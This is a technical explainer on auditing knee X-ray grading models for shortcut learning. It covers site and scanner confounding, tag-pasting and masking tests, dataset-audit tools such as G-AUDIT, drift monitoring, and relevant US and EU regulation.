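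Probes would be the easiest method to transfer. A researcher could train one on a frozen encoder's embeddings to predict which clinical centre each Osteoarthritis Initiative film came from. The probe might do worse than Koback and colleagues' purpose-trained network, because a general encoder may have discarded some traces of the centre. If the probe succeeded, the next step would be to check whether the grading head uses information about the centre.

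The formula for prevalence calibration applies to any part of the body. It may be easier to use for hospitals than for drains, because the hospital is usually in the patient's record. A new hospital would need enough graded films of its own to fit the correction. The published version is for a yes-or-no diagnosis, so a developer would have to adapt it to five KL grades or apply it to a threshold such as grade 2.

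Neither this correction nor rebalancing could repair the model with the planted knee tag using its original training films, because the tag and grade 2 always coincided in them. The rates in the correction formula would be 100% and 0%, so calculating the odds would require dividing by zero. Rebalancing would have no exceptions to repeat unless someone first made some, as with OSCAR.

RoentMod's generator was trained on chest films, so a knee version would need a different generator. Researchers could use that version to check whether adding an osteophyte changes the predicted grade as it should. Testing for a hospital-tag shortcut doesn't require a generator, because researchers can paste a tag directly onto a film. If the model can read text, it would be worth testing several hospital names, including some absent from the knee training films, because the model may have learned something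 about those names from other data.

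## Auditing a knee model before clinical use

Before anyone uses her knee model on patients, the engineer could audit it in several steps, one of which is pasting a hospital's name onto a film. She needs several because each can miss a fault that another would catch. For example, a model can ignore every tag and still rely on image differences between scanners. The table lists the steps in a workable order, with what each requires.

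| Step | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|
| 1. Count KL grades by site and scanner | Grade, site and scanner for every training film |
| 2. Try to predict the site from the image | The training films |
| 3. Paste in, remove and exchange tags | The finished model and a few hundred films |
| 4. Cover the joint, then everything else | The model, and films with the joint outlined |
| 5. Report results within each site | Graded test films with the site recorded |
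| 6. Test at new hospitals | Graded films from hospitals that supplied no training data |
| 7. Monitor after deployment | The model's output and a sample of regraded films |

A hospital that buys a finished grader can do most of the last five steps itself. It needs the developer's training films or cooperation for the first two.

### Grades, sites and scanners in the training films

For North and South, the first count would show the gap in osteoarthritis rates. The auditor should count each grade separately. In the planted-tag experiment, a count that only compared osteoarthritic knees with healthy ones would have linked the tag to disease, but would not have shown that severely damaged knees never carried it. She should also look through some films from every site, because the records may not mention lettering or side-marker style.

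If all sites and scanners have nearly the same mix of grades, recognising the site or scanner can do little to help a model predict the grade. An uneven mix shows that this shortcut would help, but not that any model uses it.

The second step is to train a separate network to predict which site took each film, as Koback and colleagues did for the Osteoarthritis Initiative's clinics. The auditor learns more if she repeats this after each stage of image preparation. If the network can identify the site from whole films but not after she erases the text, it was probably relying mainly on the lettering. If it still succeeds on films cropped to the joint, the image of the joint itself contains information about the site.

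Such traces are likely because cropping removes only the pixels around the joint, while the detector and the manufacturer's software also affect the pixels of the bone. Shrinking the image removes some fine detail, but it may not remove everything that distinguishes one machine from another.

### The Johns Hopkins dataset audit

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) have automated these two steps. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) describes their method, G-AUDIT, which gives every recorded attribute of a dataset two scores. *Utility* measures how much the attribute reveals about the diagnosis, and *detectability* measures how well a network can infer the attribute from the image. An attribute that scores high on both is a candidate shortcut. G-AUDIT extends the method in *Data AUDIT* (2023). ICT&health's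 *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026) reported G-AUDIT's publication in *npj Digital Medicine* in July 2026.

Utility is the mutual information between the attribute *A* and the diagnosis *Y*:

utility = H(*Y*) − H(*Y* | *A*)

H(*Y*) is the uncertainty about the diagnosis, in bits, and H(*Y* | *A*) is the uncertainty that remains once the attribute is known. For North and South together, knowing the hospital reduces the uncertainty from 0.97 bits to 0.85, so the utility is about 0.12 bits. For the four invented centres with osteoarthritis rates from 35% to 50%, the utility is about 0.009 bits. G-AUDIT also corrects for chance and rescales the result so that an attribute identical to the diagnosis scores 1.

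Drenkow and colleagues tried the method on a public collection of 25,331 photographs of skin lesions, which a model would classify as malignant or benign.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Original image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Original image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Patient's age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Patient's sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
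| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

An image's original height and width have no medical meaning, but they can indicate which camera or clinic it came from. The team resized and cropped every image to the same dimensions before the test, but a network could still recover much of the information about the original size. This is good evidence against assuming that a standard crop makes knee films from different machines alike.

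A utility of 0.05 looks negligible, so the team devised a way to convert utility into a loss of AUC. They inserted an artificial mark that any network can detect, such as a watermark, and varied how often it matched the diagnosis. They trained a model at each level of agreement and tested it with the usual association and with the association reversed. At the utility of the top three skin attributes, the AUC differed by about 0.2 between the two tests. This is an approximate worst case, because the mark is perfectly detectable and few hospitals would reverse the association completely.

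North has more damaged knees than South, so a network could partly guess the hospital from the damage itself. This is a problem for both the detectability score and step 2. For this reason, Drenkow and colleagues train a separate attribute predictor within each diagnosis when the disease determines the image. For knees, this would mean one site predictor for grade 0 films, another for grade 1, and so on.

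But readers assign KL grades by looking at the film, so splitting by grade can create a difference between sites. Suppose two hospitals have identical films, but readers at one of them call smaller spurs "definite". Among grade 2 films, that hospital's spurs will be smaller on average, and a network could use them to tell the hospitals apart. Drenkow and colleagues warn about this kind of error in general terms. An auditor of a knee collection should probably run the test both with and without the split. In Drenkow and colleagues' experiments on medical notes, the two versions gave similar results.

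G-AUDIT can rank many attributes without anyone suspecting a particular one, but only if somebody has recorded them. The paper suggests that it would have automatically found shortcuts that earlier researchers discovered by hand, such as X-ray watermarks and chest drains. It could do so only if the dataset had a column for the watermark or drain, or for something closely associated with it. The planted knee tag depended on the osteoarthritis grade, not the clinic, so an audit of the clinic attribute would have missed it.

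The same limit applies to an example in the news coverage. ICT&health and The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* both describe a cancer clinic that often placed rulers beside lesions, so a model could learn to associate rulers with cancer. The 2025 paper's skin audit didn't include rulers as an attribute. To include them, someone would first have had to go through the photographs and note which ones contained a ruler.

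### Pasting, removing and exchanging tags

The tag test shows directly whether a finished model responds to a tag. Suppose the engineer has 400 untagged films that her model grades as something other than 2. She pastes a tag onto each film and runs the model again, then repeats this with a blank patch of the same size in the same place. These numbers are invented, but they resemble what a model trained on the planted tag would produce.

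| Change to the film | Films that become grade 2 | Spurious score |
|---|---|---|
| Tag pasted in | 372 of 400 | 0.93 |
| Blank patch pasted in | 12 of 400 | 0.03 |

Pasting in a tag adds letters, but it also covers whatever was underneath and creates a sharp-edged rectangle. A knee near the boundary between two grades might change grade after almost any such disturbance. The blank patch covers the same area with the same rectangle but has no letters, so it measures these side effects. At least 360 of the 372 changes therefore depended on what was printed on the tag. With 400 films, the 95% confidence intervals are roughly 0.90 to 0.95 for the tag and 0.02 to 0.05 for the patch, so chance cannot explain the gap.

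If the blank patch had changed the model's output on 360 films, the tag's score of 0.93 would have reflected a reaction to a rectangle in the corner rather than to the hospital's name. The model would still have had a serious fault, and replacing the tag with a black box, a common way to remove identifying text, would not have fixed it.

Other patches can narrow the cause further. A tag with scrambled letters tests whether any lettering has the same effect, and another hospital's tag tests whether the particular name matters. Moving the tag to a different corner tests whether its position matters. The engineer should cut real tags out of films where possible, because a network may respond to the exact typeface and brightness of the originals and not to a typed imitation.

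She also doesn't know in advance which grade a tag might shift predictions towards, so she should test the tags from every training site, with a blank patch as the control each time, and count how many predictions move into each of the five grades. If she tested only for moves into grade 4, she would miss a tag that shifts predictions towards grade 2.

A natural tag would probably give a much lower spurious score than the planted one, even if the model used it on every film. In the North and South example, the tag changes the odds of osteoarthritis sixfold. Let *r* be how many times as common a joint's appearance is in diseased knees as in healthy ones. The predicted odds are then

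North's tag: 1.5 × *r*

South's tag: 0.25 × *r*

The model diagnoses osteoarthritis when the odds exceed 1, which happens above *r* = 0.67 with North's tag and above *r* = 4 with South's. Exchanging the tags changes the diagnosis only for knees between those two values. If 8% of knees fall in that range, 92% of diagnoses stay the same and the test might look reassuring, even though the odds change sixfold on every film. The engineer should therefore record the change in the predicted probabilities as well as the changes in grade.

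Removing a tag tests the model on films that originally had one. The engineer has to fill the gap to match the surrounding background, for the same reason she needs the blank patch. This is easy in an empty corner but hard where the letters overlap bone.

Swapping tags between two films avoids much of this problem, because both films have a tag before and after. But a film from South with North's tag still has traces of South's scanner. A model that uses both the tag and these traces to recognise the hospital may change its answer only slightly, so a small effect doesn't show that the model ignores hospitals.

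A model that passes all of these tests doesn't respond much to those tags on those films. The tests provide little evidence about its response to scanner traces, which nobody can cut out and paste. The engineer could change the sharpness or contrast of each film and see whether the grades change, but that tests only the properties she thought to alter. Edited films like those made for chest models could extend the test to signs of disease.

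### Covering the joint, then everything else

Next, the engineer covers the joint. With no joint visible, the model's grades should lose most of their correlation with the readers' grades. Then she covers everything except the joint, and the model's grades should stay nearly the same as on the full image. As a control, she can cover an area of the same size away from the joint.

She can run this test on the finished model or retrain a model on the covered films. Retraining, as Prezja and colleagues did with the joint removed, shows how much information about the grade the surroundings contain, but not whether a model trained on whole films uses that information.

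Testing the finished model on films with the joint covered comes closer to answering the engineer's question, but a knee with a black box in the middle is unlike anything in the model's training data. If the model calls all such films grade 0, it may be reacting arbitrarily to the box. Because many knees are grade 0, accuracy alone could then wrongly suggest that the model can still grade them. The engineer should check whether the predictions still rise with the true grade. If they do, the model is using information from outside the joint.

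The model may be using something legitimate outside the joint, such as a sign of leg alignment or body weight. A good result with only the joint visible does not rule out a shortcut, since the scanner also leaves traces in that part of the image. Masking mainly helps to locate a problem that the tag test has missed, such as an unusual border or a style of side marker.

### Results within each site

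The auditor should next report the model's accuracy, AUC and kappa separately for each site and scanner, because combining hospitals with different disease rates can by itself raise the pooled AUC. If the records are good enough, she can also match diseased and healthy films by scanner and patient, as in the hip study.

Accuracy estimates for small sites will be uncertain. If the model assigns the exact grade to 70% of a clinic's 50 films, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to 81%. A table of such results may appear to show good and bad sites when the differences are mostly due to chance. Leaving small sites out of the table would be worse, because a fault confined to one of them could then go unnoticed in the overall average.

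The same approach works for films with and without a suspected signal. In *Shortcuts in Public Medical Image Datasets* (2022), Jiménez-Sánchez, Skovdal and colleagues tested a breast cancer classifier with an AUC of 0.78. The AUC fell to 0.682 when they removed the images that contained text. They identified the text as a shortcut and presented the drop as a warning about clinical use.

The model may well have used the text, but this test can't establish that, because removing those images changed more than the text. Images from hospitals or machines that print text might show larger tumours, which are easier to detect. Cancer may also have been more common among the images with text, which could have inflated the AUC on the full set in the same way as pooling hospitals. A better test would keep the images and erase only the text, as the engineer does in step 3.

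The same study includes a pneumothorax classifier with an AUC of 0.93 overall, 0.96 on films with chest drains and 0.89 on films without. The AUC may be higher on films with drains because those patients had larger pneumothoraces. The gap could also mean that the model uses the drain, but a drain is visible in both the diseased and the healthy films of that group, so its presence alone doesn't separate them.

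*Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) controls the comparison more closely by building test sets from chosen combinations of pneumothorax and chest drain. An auditor of a knee model could do the same with tags. One test set would have North's tag on the diseased knees and South's on the healthy ones, and a second would have the reverse. If she pastes the tags onto the same films for both sets, a model that ignores the tags should do equally well on each. If she selects films that already carry the tags, the two sets will also differ in patients and scanners.

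### New hospitals, and the months after

Testing a model at new hospitals shows whether its grades hold up away from the training sites. The test can't identify the cause of a drop in performance, and it can miss a shortcut because the new films may share it with the training data. The engineer should test on films as they will arrive in practice, with their tags and borders. The teams that tested their grading models in Bangladesh and China removed text first, so their results apply to a hospital only if its software removes text the same way.

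The auditor should test the model at hospitals with different scanners and different proportions of severe disease. If the developer plans to adjust the model to each new hospital, the audit has to cover the adjusted version, because local training can introduce a shortcut that the original model didn't have, particularly if it pools data from several clinics.

After deployment, a hospital may replace a scanner, update its image processing, or redesign its tag following a merger. Dombrowski, Prenner and Kainz (2024), in *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis*, use the term *data drift* for any change over time in the images, the diagnoses or the relation between them. They recommend testing the model again when drift appears, to find out whether the change is harmful.

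Monitoring the images can reveal a new scanner within days, before anyone has checked a diagnosis. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (Selby, González Solares and colleagues, 2025) presents quality-control tools for this kind of monitoring on chest films, developed and tested with data from 39 centres in seven countries. A hospital can also chart the share of knees that the model assigns to each grade, separately for each scanner. If the planted-tag model were used at a clinic that printed the same tag on every film, it would assign grade 2 to nearly all of that clinic's knees, and the shift would appear on the chart almost immediately.

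A weaker shortcut would cause a smaller shift, which could be mistaken for a change in patients. To find it, the hospital needs readers to regrade a random sample of films without seeing the model's grade. If the model and readers agreed exactly on 70% of films before deployment, regrading about 170 films gives an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 60%. A clinic that images ten knees a week would need about four months to collect that many.

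Dombrowski and colleagues also review methods that estimate accuracy when nobody has checked the diagnoses. These could save work, but an estimate based on the model's own confidence would be a poor way to catch a shortcut, because the model can be confidently wrong. They note that methods for detecting and correcting drift have so far been little used in medical imaging.

A change the hospital plans itself is easier to handle. Before introducing a new tag, the hospital can paste the design onto a few hundred stored films and repeat step 3.

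### Searching inside the network

Some tools look for shortcuts in the network's internal features, or embeddings. ShortKit-ML, an open-source toolkit by Cajas and colleagues, has more than 20 detection methods, most of which need only the embeddings, the diagnoses and the recorded attributes. It checks whether the embeddings still contain information about an attribute after accounting for the diagnosis, and counts how many methods detect it.

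The team benchmarked 13 of the methods and, in one experiment, applied 12 of them to artificial embeddings with a known shortcut strength. Three methods flagged a shortcut even when there was none, and four never flagged one, so only the other five gave any information about whether a shortcut was present. The team's rule for strong agreement, which requires at least 7 of the 12 methods to flag a shortcut, gave no false alarms. But it would have missed the weakest shortcut, which only five methods flagged, presumably including the three that always do.

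The results on chest films also show that the number of methods flagging an attribute doesn't measure how strong the signal is. In one set of embeddings, a simple classifier could identify the patient's sex almost perfectly, yet only 6 of 13 methods flagged it. In the same experiments, simple classifiers failed to find race, while several other methods flagged it. Running several methods therefore makes sense, but the auditor should check which ones flagged the attribute, not just how many.

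For knee radiographs, the attribute could be the clinic or scanner, although Cajas and colleagues tested only sex, age and race on medical images. A positive result would be a reason to return to the tag and masking tests, but, as they acknowledge, it would not prove reliance.

ShortKit-ML, like G-AUDIT, can check only the attributes in its records. *There Are No Shortcuts to Anywhere Worth Going* (Boland, Goatman and colleagues, 2024) starts without a list of attributes and instead uses *prediction depth*, the layer of the network at which an image's predicted class settles. To measure it, one attaches probes to successive layers and finds the earliest layer from which all the probes' predictions match the network's final answer. The predicted class settles in earlier layers for easy images than for hard ones.

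A shortcut can make hard images easy to classify. Grade 2 knees are normally among the hardest, so many of them should settle late in an ordinary model. If a model relies on the planted tag, tagged grade 2 knees might settle unusually early because the network no longer has to assess a faint spur. This is a prediction, since Boland and colleagues didn't test the knee models.

To find the layers where a shortcut appears, they compared prediction depths using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures the difference between two probability distributions and is unrelated to the Kellgren-Lawrence grade. They located these layers for several shortcuts, datasets and network types, and found that a shortcut's visual complexity was correlated with the depth at which it appeared and with how much the model relied on it.

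The method shows the engineer where to start looking, but it doesn't identify the shortcut. A film can also settle early without a shortcut, because a severely deformed knee is easy to grade. The comparison also needs a reference without the shortcut, which she may not have for a finished product. She could still list the films that settle earliest within each grade and look at what they have in common. If most of the early grade 2 films carried the same tag, she would know to paste that tag in step 3.

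### What regulators ask for

US and European rules address much of what this audit covers, but in general terms. They deal with data, performance and monitoring, and don't prescribe a tag test.

The closest US document is FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, a January 2025 draft on what developers should submit and how they should manage a device over its lifetime. It recommends that developers describe where their data came from and report performance for relevant subgroups. It also includes an example of a model card, a short summary of a model's purpose, data and results. A model card for a knee grader could list results by site and scanner, so that a hospital could check whether the tests included its own equipment.

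The draft is marked as not for implementation, and its recommendations are not binding. In a priority list current in early 2026, the FDA put the final version on its B-list, the lower of two tiers. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported in October that AI was again among the agency's guidance priorities, this time for fiscal year 2027. Three of the G-AUDIT researchers work at the FDA, but that doesn't make their method a requirement.

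FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), covers plans in which a developer describes future changes to a model in advance, so that each change doesn't need a new submission. A developer could use such a plan to retrain a knee grader on films from new hospitals. It would make sense to include the tag test and the site-by-site results among the checks each new version must pass.

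In the European Union, a knee grader is a medical device under the Medical Device Regulation of 2017. Software that supports diagnosis generally needs approval from an independent body, and the manufacturer must provide clinical evidence and keep monitoring the product once it is on the market. These duties apply whether or not the software uses AI.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds requirements for high-risk systems, which include AI medical devices that need independent approval. Developers must examine their data for biases that could affect health and safety, and take account of the setting where people will use the system. Both duties would reasonably cover a difference in disease rates between hospitals that a model can tell apart, although the Act doesn't mention hospital tags or scanners. Where appropriate, the instructions must also describe the system's performance for specific groups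 of people.

The Act requires a system to be transparent enough for users to interpret its output and use it appropriately. It also requires that the people overseeing the system can stay aware that they may tend to rely on it too much. It doesn't require an attribution map, and supplying one would not show that the developer had checked for shortcuts. Clinicians in Jabbour's study had maps and still followed the biased models.

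The EU AI Act takes effect in stages, though *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh, 2025) gives only 2026 as its start date. The 2024 text applies the high-risk requirements to AI in medical devices from August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until August 2028 at the latest. A hospital that wants the results of a tag test before the requirements apply can make them a condition of purchase.
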